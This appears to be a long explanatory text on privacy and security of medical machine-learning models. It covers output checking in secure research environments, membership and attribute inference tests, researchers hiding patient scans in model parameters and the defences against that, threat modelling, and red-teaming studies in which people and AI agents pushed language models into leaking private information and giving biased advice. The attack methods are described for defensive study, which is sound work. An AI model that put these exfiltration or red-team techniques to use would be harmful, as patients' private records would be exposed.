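A trained model's parameters summarise many records, as a regression's do, but there may be millions of them, usually in a binary file that people can't read. The file may also contain patient records. Support vector machines store some of their training records by design, and a common regression function in the statistical language R saves its training data with the model by default.

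Other leaks are not visible in any one part of the file. In a random forest, which combines many decision trees, each tree may put a patient in a large group, but that patient may be the only one in all of those groups. Membership inference depends on how a model responds to a record, so a checker could read every parameter and still not know whether the attack would work.

Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021), in *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)*, report interviews covering 14 environments in the UK and 6 in other countries. None had mature processes or tools for checking models, and they relied on manual checks, which Jefferson and colleagues thought were probably inadequate. The paper lists output checkers as a source of risk, because most had little experience of machine learning and had to judge risks they didn't understand.

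If secure research environments refuse to release any models, other researchers can't reproduce results that depend on those models, and hospitals can't use the models.

### Careless researchers, hidden data and outside attackers

In 2022, GRAIMATTER, a publicly funded UK project, published the first detailed guidance for secure research environments. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) divides the risks by who causes them.

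| Source of the risk | What happens | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Careless researcher | Exports a model without realising that it contains or reveals patient data | Agreement on model types before the project, safer training settings, checks on the file's size and contents |
| Researcher who hides data | Puts records inside the model file on purpose | Review of the training code, open file formats only, comparison with a copy saved after training |
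| Outside attacker | Obtains or queries the model after release and infers patient data | Simulated attacks before release, limits on queries afterwards |

One of DARE UK's examples of carelessness uses public hospital data. Researchers train a support vector machine to predict whether patients will survive a hospital admission. When they ask to export the model, checkers find exact copies of 441 of the 798 patient records in its file. The researchers can't delete the records because the model would stop working without them. They have to train another kind of model or keep this one on a secure server, and could have avoided the problem by talking to staff at the start.

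Checking file size can catch some of these mistakes, since a model should usually be far smaller than its training data. Large neural networks are an exception.

Checkers used to worry very little about researchers deliberately hiding data in their outputs. Ritchie and colleagues write that there is no evidence of researchers doing this in secure environments, and that concealing data in a table takes a lot of effort for little reward. A model file can hold much more data, including whole medical images, which are worth more to a thief than a few numbers. Staff can read the training code for signs of hiding, but a skilled researcher could probably disguise them.

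To simulate an outside attacker, staff need records that were not used to train the model. DARE UK therefore recommends that environments hold some records back before giving researchers the rest. Staff should hold back either all of a patient's records or none, because someone with several hospital visits could otherwise appear in both sets. Staff can also use the held-back records to check whether the model performs as well as the researchers say. If it does much worse, it has probably overfitted.

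An environment can also let people use a model without releasing the file, by hosting the model on a secure server and limiting who may query it and how often. The model may then contain patient data as long as its outputs don't reveal any. DARE UK warns that limits built into software on the user's own computer are easier to break than those on a server.

The project's literature search found no case of a data breach through a trained model. DARE UK says this is because such models were so new, especially in health, and argues for putting checks in place before a breach occurs.

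### From the first warning to the release report

Members of the project built a free Python package, now called SACRO-ML, for these checks. Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) explain how it works in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*. The checks begin before training, when the researcher chooses the model's settings. For a decision tree, one important setting is the minimum number of patients at the end of each branch. The usual default is one, so a branch may describe a single person. The environment can set a higher minimum, such as five, in a file that researchers can't edit. The package warns researchers who choose a riskier value and uses differentially private training where a suitable version exists.

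After training, the package saves a copy of the model. When the researcher asks to release the model, the package compares it with the saved copy. In one of DARE UK's sample reports, someone trained a random forest with as few as two patients at the end of a branch, then changed the recorded minimum to ten without retraining. The new setting looks safe, but the comparison reveals the change, and the report recommends refusing release.

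The package then attacks the model. One of its attacks is LiRA, which uses reference models to judge what would be normal for each record. Another is a worst-case membership test that gives the simulated attacker more help than a real one would have:

1. Staff collect the model's outputs for patients who were in the training data and patients who were not.
2. They give the attacker half of these outputs, along with the correct answers.
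3. The attacker trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of patient apart.
4. Staff test this classifier on the other half.

Someone who already had this information would not need to attack the model. The purpose is to estimate how much a better future attack might achieve, without having to know how that attack would work.

The GRAIMATTER team compared this worst-case test with more realistic attacks that used a reference model, in more than a million experiments on tables of health data. The worst-case test often found a risk that the realistic attack missed, but the reverse rarely happened. The team also found that some random forest settings gave an attack AUC of 0.5 on one dataset and 1.0 on another, so staff can't approve a model just because its settings were safe elsewhere.

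Finally, the package produces a report with the results and a recommendation. The output checker makes the decision, using limits the environment has agreed with whoever is legally responsible for the data.

### The attribute risk ratio

SACRO-ML also tests attribute inference. It takes a patient's record, removes one value, such as smoking status, and tries every possible replacement. If one value makes the model clearly more confident than the others, the simulated attacker guesses that value; otherwise, it makes no guess. A record counts as vulnerable if the guess is right or, for a numerical attribute such as weight, within 10% of the true value.

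The package repeats this for the training records and for test records the model has not seen, then calculates

$$\text{attribute risk ratio}=\frac{\text{share of training records that are vulnerable}}{\text{share of test records that are vulnerable}}.$$

If 30% of training records and 24% of test records are vulnerable, the ratio is 30/24, or 1.25. General patterns the model learned explain the 24%, just as the link between gene and dose explained most of the warfarin attack's success. The extra 6 percentage points suggest that the model reveals something about the patients in its training data. A ratio of 1 or less gives no sign of this.

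The ratio can mislead when few records are vulnerable. If the shares are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 2, but the model exposes only one extra patient in 200. Yeom and colleagues' measure subtracts one share from the other, so it would be only 0.5 percentage points.

A gap between the training and test shares can also arise by chance. With 200 records in each set, shares of 30% and 24% mean 60 vulnerable training records and 48 vulnerable test records. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in eleven even if the model leaked nothing. For a harmless attribute, the ratio should be above 1 about half the time, so a checker who refused every model with a ratio above 1 would refuse many safe ones. DARE UK recommends reporting confidence intervals where possible, which would help. Smith and colleagues also expect staff and researchers to discuss which attributes are sensitive enough to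 matter.

### Looking for cheap signs of risk

LiRA can require 50 to 100 reference models for every model it tests, so Preen and Smith looked for quicker ways to find risky models. They studied decision trees, random forests and XGBoost, another method that combines many trees. They used results from one dataset of 1,776 intensive care patients to write simple rules for predicting which training settings would be among the riskiest 20%, then tested the rules on five other datasets.

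| Model | Average accuracy | Riskiest settings found | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 91.4% | 86–98% | 68–77% |
| Random forest | 95.2% | 87–95% | 80–87% |
| XGBoost | 94.1% | 78–94% | 76–92% |

A rule that called every setting low-risk would be right 80% of the time, so accuracy is weaker evidence than the other two columns that the rules are useful. Deep trees, large numbers of trees and small groups at the ends of branches were common warning signs.

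Avoiding the riskiest settings usually reduced accuracy only slightly. For random forests on one dataset, it lowered the best diagnostic AUC by 0.005 and the attack's AUC by 0.13. Preen and Smith suggest that researchers who want to release a model with high-risk settings should first have to show that they need those settings.

They also adapted the three rules for tables into measurements of a finished model. These compare the number of parameters with the number of records, find the smallest group of patients who receive the same output, and check whether any prediction is almost completely certain. When the combined measurement indicated a risk, LiRA nearly always found one too. LiRA also found risks in many models that passed, so these measurements can help staff reject a model but can't show that one is safe.

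Even the evidence for rejecting models is weaker than it sounds, because any LiRA score above zero counted as a risk. Across about 73,600 combinations of model, settings and dataset, LiRA identified significantly more members than expected by chance in only 451 cases at a low false-positive rate, and in 97 at an even lower one. Small datasets may partly explain this. Three of the six had fewer than 2,000 patients, and among 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means one person wrongly identified as a member. A different measure, based on the records with the highest and lowest LiRA confidence, was significant much more often.

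### The current package and its use

SACRO-ML reached version 2.0.1 in September 2026. It now includes the measurements of finished models that need little computing power, as well as LiRA, attribute inference and a newer membership attack. It works with many models built in scikit-learn and PyTorch, two widely used Python libraries. Staff can also run some of the attacks on a list of a model's predictions, which helps when researchers have used another programming language.

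It is unclear how many environments use the package. Its release page lists funders but no users, and Ritchie and colleagues mention real-life trials of the GRAIMATTER recommendations without saying where they took place.

The evidence behind the package also comes mainly from tables of patient data. GRAIMATTER's recommendations exclude medical images and models that researchers adapt from ones trained elsewhere. Many clinical models use images, are adapted from other models, or both. Membership in the training data is harder to define for images, since changing one pixel technically creates a new image that still shows the same patient.

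### Whether worst-case tests are too strict

Once a model file leaves the secure environment, staff can't control who attacks it or take it back. LiRA did not exist when many older models were released, and a test based only on the attacks known at the time would have missed those models' vulnerability to it. This is the best reason to give the simulated attacker extra help.

But a worst-case test can make a fairly safe model look dangerous. DARE UK gives the example of an attack that is right 80% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. If one person in 100 was in the training data, only 4% of the people it flags are members. A research environment that considered only the 80% figure might block a model that no real attacker could use to identify anyone with confidence.

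Output checking has been too cautious before. Ritchie once argued that researchers should withhold at least one coefficient from every regression to rule out a theoretical attack, but later concluded that this was unnecessary because the attack was very unlikely in practice. Experience may similarly show that some precautions for models are unnecessary.

A strict test does less harm if failing it leads to other safeguards instead of a ban. The environment's staff could ask researchers to retrain the model with safer settings, or put it on a secure server. Hosting costs money, though, and makes the model harder for other researchers to examine.

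Passing the worst-case test does not prove that a model is safe either. The test looks for a general difference between the outputs for members and non-members, so it could miss a patient whose result looks ordinary among all the results but is unusual for that record. LiRA is designed to detect such cases. Running both tests reduces the chance of missing a vulnerable patient, but neither covers every possible attack. For example, an attacker with the model file could also study its parameters.

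### What output checkers need

Output checkers and computer scientists often mean different things by risk. According to Ritchie and colleagues, computer scientists tend to measure how often an attack is right. Checkers also want to stop anyone from believing, even wrongly, that they have identified a patient, because data providers depend on public trust. An attack that is right only 4% of the time may reassure a computer scientist, but a newspaper could still report that someone had found a politician's medical record.

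The old rules can also be hard to apply to models. A checker would normally question a table showing that every patient in a small group had a disease. A decision tree may contain hundreds of such branches, and Ritchie and colleagues say nobody has settled whether any one of them matters.

Most environments can't afford a machine learning specialist for every project. DARE UK estimates that a few days of training may be enough for someone with substantial experience in the field, but probably not for others. It suggests that environments share a pool of experts. This could work because researchers ask to export models much less often than tables, so there is time to review each model in detail.

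Reviewing one model can still miss information that several models reveal together. Checkers already know this problem from tables. If one table shows 12 people with HIV among 50 patients, and an updated table shows 13 among the same 50 plus one more, the new patient has HIV. Preen and Smith's published version (2026) warns that an environment may face a similar risk when it releases many models trained on the same data. GRAIMATTER did not address this risk, so environments that follow its recommendations still need to track what they have already released.

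## Patient images hidden in exported models (from 2022)

A dishonest researcher in a secure research environment could train a model that performs its medical task but also stores patient scans in its file, so the scans leave when the model is exported. DARE UK's guidance includes this risk. In 2022, a team at Inria, France's national institute for computer science, showed that the attack was possible with CT and MRI scans.

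The attacker could also be an outsider who has stolen an honest researcher's login. The Inria team suggests motives including building a valuable private dataset, damaging the hospital's reputation and demanding a ransom. All the evidence so far comes from experiments.

### Accidental and deliberate leaks

Model inversion exploits information that a model leaks by accident. Amit, Levy and Mirsky (2023) point out in *Transpose Attack* that attackers who rely on accidental memorisation can't choose which records the model retains, and that complete records are hard to extract from large networks. An insider can choose which records to store in the model. The reconstructions from shared updates and model outputs were often blurry or generic, but an insider starts with the original scans and only needs enough room in the model to hold them.

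Many of the usual precautions therefore don't help. Reducing overfitting limits accidental memorisation, but it doesn't stop someone from deliberately hiding data in the model. Membership tests examine a model's outputs, which may look normal even if its parameters contain hundreds of scans.

### How much room a model has

The idea comes from *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017). In the paper's attack, the attacker supplies training code to someone with private data, never sees the data or the training, and later obtains the finished model. In one test, a text classifier's parameters contained 70% of its 10,000 training documents, and the classifier was as accurate as an ordinary one.

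This works because models store their parameters more precisely than they need to. A parameter usually takes up 32 bits, and the last of these have almost no effect on the model's predictions. Song and colleagues could replace more than half of each parameter's bits before accuracy dropped significantly. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) confirms that the models it examined needed only limited precision and had a lot of room for hidden data.

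A model with 8 million parameters, which is small for medical imaging, takes up 32 MB. If half of that is spare, 16 MB can be filled. A 512 by 512 pixel greyscale X-ray takes about 0.26 MB at one byte per pixel, so about 60 would fit uncompressed, or about 600 if compression made them ten times smaller.

### Experiments on CT and MRI scans

*Data Stealing Attack on Medical Images* (Li, Ayache and Delingette, 2022) applied the idea to two public datasets, LiTS (abdominal CT scans) and BraTS (brain MRI scans). The attacker compresses the scans inside the secure environment, exports them in the file of a working model and rebuilds them outside. The model's official task was to outline the liver or a brain tumour.

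These scans are three-dimensional and can contain a hundred or more slices, so compression matters much more than it does for X-rays. The team estimated how large a file would have to be to carry 100 of them:

| Scans | Compression | Exported file |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT | Standard ZIP | 13,466 MB |
| Abdominal CT | Neural network, higher quality | 2,800 MB |
| Abdominal CT | Neural network, lower quality | 828 MB |
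| Brain MRI | Standard ZIP | 260 MB |
| Brain MRI | Neural network | 692 MB |

The program that rebuilds the scans took up about 600 MB of each neural network file, so ZIP was the better choice for the MRI scans.

The model that carried the scans was noticeably worse at its official task of outlining livers. Its Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline and equals 1 for a perfect match, was 0.87, compared with 0.93 for an ordinary model. A hospital with no ordinary model for comparison might still have accepted it. The stolen scans were nearly as useful for research as the originals. A new model trained on them scored 0.926, while one trained on the originals scored 0.928.

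In *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (Li, Ayache and Delingette, 2025), the team improved the method so that a model file of about 300 MB could carry at least 100 scans. The recovered scans had a structural similarity of about 0.996 to the originals, and the team describes them as hard to tell from the originals by eye. Fine details were blurrier when the attacker had prepared the compression program outside the hospital, on other patients' scans. The exported models still outlined livers and tumours well.

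### Limits on imports and file size

The 2025 study recommends that hospitals verify users, require more than a password to log in, and check the origin and purpose of every imported model. Importing a compression program made the attack much simpler, because the attacker didn't have to smuggle out the program that rebuilds the images. But researchers have good reason to import models trained elsewhere, which often make their own models more accurate, and an attacker could disguise a compression program as one.

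A cap on file size limits how much anyone can steal. At the 2022 study's lower quality, a CT scan took up 2.2 MB on average, so the 16 MB of spare room in a small model would hold only seven scans. The cap doesn't affect the accuracy of a small model, but it rules out larger models that may be better. A cap high enough to allow common image models wouldn't stop much, since VGG16, a widely used network, takes up 576 MB, nearly twice the size of the file that carried 100 scans.

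Comparing the file with the model's declared design is more useful. A model with 8 million parameters at 32 bits each should take up about 32 MB, so if the file is 60 MB, the researcher has to explain the other 28 MB. Staff can also look for stored values that no layer uses, or for a second output branch unrelated to the medical task. They could then copy only the declared parameters into a new file, which would leave out any extra data without reducing accuracy. None of these steps reveals data hidden within the ordinary parameters, because hiding it there doesn't change the model's size or design.

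### Noise and lower precision

The simplest way to remove data from the spare bits is to overwrite them with random ones, as Song and colleagues suggest. When they filled those bits with stolen data, accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points, so random bits should do about as little harm. Storing each parameter in fewer bits would also remove most of the spare room, but the model would become less accurate if the hospital removed too many.

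Adding noise to whole parameters affects hidden data even when it isn't confined to the spare bits. In the 2025 study, Li and colleagues found that this made tightly compressed scans impossible to rebuild, because one small error in the compressed data can ruin everything after it. But an attacker who expects noise can store the scans in a bulkier form that tolerates errors. This reduced the number of scans 40-fold for CT and 30-fold for MRI, so a file of about 626 MB could carry only 4 CT or 42 MRI scans. Those scans remained clear at any noise level the medical model could tolerate, so adding enough noise to destroy them would leave the hospital with a model of little use.

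The study calls this method differential privacy, but the formal guarantee doesn't apply because the noise is added after training and nothing limits how much one patient's scan can affect the parameters.

### Fine-tuning before export

A hospital can also train the model a little further on its official task before releasing it. The extra training changes the parameters and does nothing to preserve the hidden data. Thellier, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning*, compared several versions of this defence. Their own version changes the first layers most and the last layers least, because the attacks they studied depended on the early layers and the medical task depends more on the later ones.

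They tested it against Amit and colleagues' attack, which trains a classifier to reproduce chosen images when someone runs it backwards. Each model had memorised 1,000 images, or 100 for the largest X-rays. The table gives each model's diagnostic AUC and the structural similarity between the stolen images and the originals.

| Treatment before export | Skin images: AUC | Similarity | Small X-rays: AUC | Similarity | Large X-rays: AUC | Similarity |
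|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Noise, then fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Early layers changed most | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.13 |

Ordinary fine-tuning left much of the stolen data intact, while the team's version removed most of it. Diagnosis of the X-rays improved, because memorising images had interfered with learning the medical task. The large X-ray model was no better than guessing before treatment, so a simple performance test would have stopped it. Treatment also reduced the share of correct labels, from 72.7% to 70.5% for the skin images and from 64.6% to 55.3% for the large X-rays, a loss that AUC does not fully reflect.

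Thellier and colleagues also tested a modified version of the 2025 compression attack. Every treatment made the images unrecognisable, but this is weak evidence that any of them works, because the modified attack damaged the images even without treatment. In the same test, the large X-ray model did not recover its accuracy after the team's fine-tuning, probably because its densely connected layers were more sensitive to the changes. The researchers advise hospitals to monitor performance during the process and adjust the settings if it drops.

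They also checked whether the stolen images were still useful for training. A new classifier trained on stolen skin images had an AUC of 0.82 when the hospital did nothing, and 0.51 after the team's fine-tuning. The drop shows that the images had lost their research value, but not that they were anonymous.

In the 2025 compression study, Li and colleagues build fine-tuning into a four-step export check:

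1. Staff collect the model's code and the training objective, which defines what the model learns to do well.
2. They check that the objective matches the medical task.
3. They fine-tune the model themselves.
4. They confirm that every parameter has changed, and investigate any that has not.

The last step can expose a hidden branch, because training on the medical task wouldn't affect it. But a parameter can change without losing all the information it carried. Thellier and colleagues warned that attackers might adapt, and *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (Thellier, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reported that light cleaning of exported models did not reliably remove hidden images. Cleaning can also make honest researchers' models slightly worse. In the same paper, fine-tuning lowered the Dice score of a clean brain tumour model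 from 0.770 to 0.758.

The 2026 study did not test differentially private training. In principle, a strong privacy guarantee would prevent this kind of theft. But the hospital would have to accept the loss of accuracy, and it would have to run the training itself, because a researcher who controlled training could insert the scans into the model afterwards.

The study measured how similar the rebuilt images were to the originals, which the researchers call a proxy for re-identification risk. It did not test whether anyone could re-identify patients from the rebuilt images.

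### Pruning and reordering parameters

Pruning sets a model's smallest parameters to zero. *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) tested pruning on malware hidden in five networks that classify everyday photographs, and compared it with retraining and with reordering the parameters.

| Treatment | Share of original accuracy kept | Networks where it destroyed the hidden data |
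|---|---|---|
| Pruning 50% of parameters | 97–100% | 0 of 5 |
| Pruning 75% | 76–93% | 3 of 5 |
| Pruning 90% | 13–43% | 4 of 5 |
| Retraining for 50 passes through the data | 99–100% | 1 of 5 |
| Reordering | 100% | 5 of 5 |

Pruning destroyed the malware only when it also seriously damaged the model. This was a hard test for pruning, because the hidden files were at most 10 KB and the attack protected them with error correction. An attacker who wants to steal 100 scans has much less room for error correction.

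Reordering works because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. If a hospital shuffles them and keeps track of their connections, the model makes exactly the same predictions, but anyone reading the parameters in the original order gets nonsense. However, the reordered models ran 26% to 48% slower. Shuffling only some of the layers reduced the delay but gave less protection.

Two other studies support the approach. Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), in *NeuPerm*, also use reordering to disrupt hidden malware. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reordering neutralised known malware in language models with minimal effect on performance, and recommends applying it to any model from an untrusted source.

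These results may not carry over to patient scans, because a damaged scan can still reveal something, while malware usually fails if part of it is wrong. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also caution that attackers may find ways around reordering. The 2026 Inria paper suggests reordering as a stronger defence than light cleaning but did not test it.

### Detecting hidden data without a clean model

A model can perform normally and still contain hidden patient images. When Thellier and colleagues repeated the 2025 compression attack for comparison, the models with hidden scans outlined brain tumours and livers exactly as well as clean ones. Detecting the scans therefore requires examining the model's parameters or how the researcher produced them.

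In *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks*, Gilkarov and Dubin (2023) trained programs to recognise altered parameters. These were almost perfect when an attack had overwritten most of each parameter, but close to guessing when it had changed much less. They tried and failed to build one detector for all models, so they trained a separate one for each network design, using many clean examples, which hospitals rarely have. In *Model X-Ray* (2024), they tried to detect hidden malware from only a few examples, but in 2025 Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues still knew of no publicly available method that worked.

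Song and colleagues found the same difficulty in 2017. Some of their altered models had an unusual spread of parameter values, but a hospital would notice only if it knew the normal spread for that model. Others looked no different from clean models. The 2026 study measured detectability by comparing each altered model with a clean one trained in the same way, but a hospital usually wouldn't have the clean one. Thellier and colleagues call for audits that don't need this comparison, such as searching for outliers among the models on a platform.

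Amit and colleagues have a test that needs no clean model. They run the suspect network backwards and search for an input that makes it produce something like a training image. If they find one, the model probably contains hidden images. The test detects only their own attack, however, and staff have to build the backwards version of each network by hand.

Unlike someone who downloads a model from the internet, a secure research environment holds the training data and can insist on seeing the code. Staff could rerun the training and release their own copy of the model, without anything the researcher had added to the original file. This would take as much computing as the original training, and the new model's accuracy might differ slightly. It also wouldn't help if the training code itself hid the data in the model. Li and colleagues concluded in 2022 that certifying the code was probably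 a sounder defence than checking file sizes. Song and colleagues warn that reviewers may miss malicious code because it can closely resemble ordinary training methods.

### Offering queries instead of the file

If the hospital hosts the model on a secure server, as DARE UK suggests, data hidden in the parameters is useless to a thief, and the model loses no accuracy. But its answers can still leak data if the attacker controlled the training. Song and colleagues trained a model to classify faces as male or female and to respond to certain artificial images with pieces of its training data. Each answer revealed one bit, but the team rebuilt 17 recognisable faces, and the model's accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

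Stealing each face took about 10,000 queries, and the faces were only 50 pixels wide. At the same level of detail, an X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels would take about a million queries, or nearly three years at a limit of 1,000 queries a day. An attacker could reduce the number of queries by compressing the image first, so a limit slows theft but doesn't rule it out. The server could also reject queries that don't look like real scans, such as the artificial images used in this experiment.

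Hosting also means that other hospitals have to send their own patients' scans to the server if they want to test the model.

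## Simulating attackers before deployment (from 2024)

A hospital can't test a model against every possible attack, so it has to choose which attackers to simulate, based on who can reach the model and what they can do with it. If the model never leaves the hospital, nobody can use its file to carry scans out, but an employee may still be able to edit its training records. Threat modelling means working through these possibilities before deployment and choosing defences and tests to match.

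### A threat model for emergency triage

A team can build a threat model in seven steps:

1. List the assets, meaning anything worth protecting, such as patient records or accurate predictions.
2. List the attackers who might want to steal or damage them.
3. Work out what access each attacker has.
4. Trace the path from that access to the asset.
5. Describe the harm to patients.
6. Judge how likely the attack is.
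7. Choose a control that blocks the path or reveals the attack.

Suppose a hospital has a small neural network that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. It learned from 200,000 past visits, and patients with high scores see a doctor sooner. A visiting researcher trained it in the hospital's secure research environment, and a vendor plans to offer it to other hospitals through an interface. The threat model might look like this:

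| Step | Data exfiltration | Model inversion | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | The visit records | A fact about one patient, such as past drug abuse | Timely care for every group |
| Attacker | The researcher, or a thief with the researcher's login | An insurer's employee with an account on the interface | An employee who can edit past records |
| Access | Trains the model and asks to export it | Submits queries and sees exact scores | Can change whether a visit ended in admission |
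| Path | Hides records in the model file | Tries each possible value and compares the scores | Changes one group's admissions to discharges |
| Harm | Thousands of patients lose their privacy | The insurer learns about a sensitive condition | Sick patients in the group wait longer |
| Likelihood | High if the file leaves and the researcher is skilled | Low, because the attacker needs the rest of the record | Low, because it takes many edits |
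| Control | Rerun the training and release the hospital's own copy | Show a priority level instead of an exact score | Log every edit and count missed admissions by group |

Calculating how much patient data a model file could hold can change which controls look useful. A visit recorded as 64 one-byte items takes up far less room than a scan. A network with 750,000 parameters makes a 3 MB file, and if half of that is spare, it could hold about 23,000 visits. A file-size limit that would stop someone stealing CT scans would therefore do little to protect these visit records.

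For bias amplification, suppose the targeted group makes up 5% of visits and the hospital admitted 30% of that group, or 3,000 people. Kulkarni and colleagues found a significant effect on X-ray models after changing 75% of a group's positive labels. Nobody has shown that the same share applies to triage, but here it would mean changing 2,250 admission labels, about 1% of the training data. That many changes from one account would be easy to spot in an edit log.

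Estimating the likelihood of an attack is the hardest step. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, tells manufacturers that they can't calculate it from past incidents. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) instead recommends judging exploitability, or how easily someone could use a weakness. Manufacturers can assume the worst case or justify a milder one. If a hired tester exploits a weakness, the agency expects real attackers to become more able to do so as the device ages.

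The FDA also wants manufacturers to state their assumptions, and suggests assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network. In the triage example, that attacker could change a patient's blood pressure reading on its way to the model. The table omits this path because it covers only three threats. It also omits bias that arises without an attacker. If the hospital used to admit insured patients more readily than uninsured ones, the model would learn to do the same from genuine records.

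### Lists of attackers and attacks

Teams can check their threat models against published lists, although each list has gaps. *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* (Dhiman, 2026) describes four attackers: an outsider who breaks in, an insider who misuses their access, a curious cloud operator, and someone who only queries the model. All four are after data, so a hospital that used only this list would overlook an attacker who poisons the training data to harm patients.

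*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a review of security research on healthcare AI, lists seven kinds of potential attackers: patients, healthcare practitioners, cloud providers, other healthcare organisations such as insurers, researchers, rival companies and cybercriminals. It also considers what each might gain. For example, a practitioner might manipulate a model to justify unnecessary treatment, and a patient might do so to get sick leave.

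NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The 2025 edition (AI 100-2 E2025) replaced one from January 2024. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It includes case studies of real attacks and research demonstrations. MITRE updates ATLAS often, so a team should record in its threat model which version it used.

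Neither list is specific to medicine. In 2025, AAMI, a US standards body for medical technology, published CR515, a report on machine learning devices. It gives detailed guidance on threat modelling, according to *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

The research behind such lists is uneven. Of the 109 security papers Chang and colleagues reviewed, about 39% studied evasion and 36% concerned diagnostic images. Only 2% concerned predicting disease risk, so a hospital with a model for that task would find few published attacks to test, though this doesn't mean the model is safer.

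### What healthcare workers consider realistic

Chang and colleagues also asked 106 US healthcare workers, recruited through an online survey service, how realistic these attackers are. About a quarter were nurses, 15% were pharmacists, 12% were doctors, and only one person was an IT administrator.

Respondents considered several scenarios realistic, including cloud providers looking at patient data without permission, outside organisations manipulating predictions, and criminals disrupting systems with malware. They also rated how feasible it would be for each attacker to get different kinds of access, with higher numbers meaning more feasible.

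| Attacker | Access or alter training data | Read the model's parameters | Alter the data a model receives | Obtain its recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 2.19 | 1.96 | 2.40 | 4.93 |
| Healthcare practitioner | 4.78 | 3.25 | 4.58 | 5.65 |
| Cloud provider | 4.92 | 4.69 | 4.53 | 4.75 |
| Healthcare organisation | 4.16 | 3.59 | 4.01 | 5.02 |
| Healthcare researcher | 4.10 | 3.75 | 4.34 | 5.13 |
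| Rival company | 3.56 | 3.52 | 3.56 | 4.44 |
| Cybercriminal | 5.14 | 4.94 | 5.18 | 5.32 |

The ratings support the common assumption in this research that insiders and suppliers matter as much as outsiders. But the ratings are opinions, mostly from people who use these systems rather than run them, and some look too low. Researchers scored 3.75 for reading a model's parameters, although a researcher who trains a model already has its parameters. Patients scored 2.40 for altering the data a model receives, yet they supply much of that data when they describe their symptoms. Abtahi and colleagues' hypothetical attack with invented medical histories depends on patients supplying data this way.

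The survey also suggests that security researchers and hospitals focus on different systems. About 64% of respondents said healthcare AI is used in electronic health records, and 47% mentioned administrative work. Few mentioned medical imaging, the subject of over a third of the security papers. The concern respondents chose most often was inaccurate predictions caused by poor data, which can happen without any attack.

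### People trying to make ChatGPT fail

Once a team has chosen which attackers to simulate, it can use red teaming, in which people or programs try, with permission, to make a system fail. One of the larger medical exercises, *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025), brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals. They wrote 376 prompts using realistic clinical cases and looked for answers that were unsafe, inaccurate or biased, or that breached privacy. Six medically trained reviewers then checked the results.

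Of the 1,504 responses, 20.1% were inappropriate. The rate was 25.8% for GPT-3.5, 16% for GPT-4 and 17.8% for GPT-4 with internet access. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released after the event, gave inappropriate answers to 20.4% of the same prompts. OpenAI has since replaced all these models. Because the participants were trying to provoke mistakes, the percentages don't estimate how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use.

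GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 overall, but newer models gave inappropriate responses to 21.5% of the prompts that GPT-3.5 had handled appropriately (about 60 of roughly 279). A hospital that has tested one version of a model therefore can't assume that an updated version will pass the same tests, even if its average score is higher.

### Automated attackers

People can write only a limited number of prompts, so researchers have also built programs to write them. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) used AI agents as the attackers to test 15 language models in *Beyond Benchmarks*. In the privacy and bias tests, an agent began with an ordinary clinical request, read the model's answer and changed its approach. The agent continued until the model broke a rule or it ran out of attempts.

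The agents got models to leak private information in 86% of scenarios. In 81% of fairness tests, they changed a model's clinical recommendation by adding cues that exploit common errors of judgement. Elsewhere in the paper, the team reports average success rates of over 90% for privacy and over 85% for bias. The models tested included o3, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which have since been replaced by newer ones, so these results are also dated.

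Attack success rates look higher when they count repeated attempts. If a model breaks a rule in 35% of independent attempts, an attacker with five attempts would succeed at least once 88% of the time. The five-attempt rate is a fair way to simulate a persistent attacker, but it greatly overstates the risk from a doctor who asks once.

The terms also have different meanings in this study. A privacy leak is a breach of privacy rules during a conversation, such as sharing a patient's details with someone who has no right to them. The agents did not try to recover training records. The bias tests checked whether a recommendation changed with the patient's background, the tone of the request or a misleading cue. They did not check whether the model had widened a disparity in its training data, or whether anyone had poisoned that data. A model could pass all these tests and still reproduce a patient's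 notes when given the details of an appointment.

A study with a different design made similar models look much safer. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), Feier, Kocaman and colleagues tested 11 language models on a fixed set of 690 scenarios written by three clinicians, and gave partial credit. GPT-4o, which Pan and colleagues had also tested, scored an average of 0.948 out of 1. When the team changed patients' demographic details, errors on fairness tasks rose by 10–20%.

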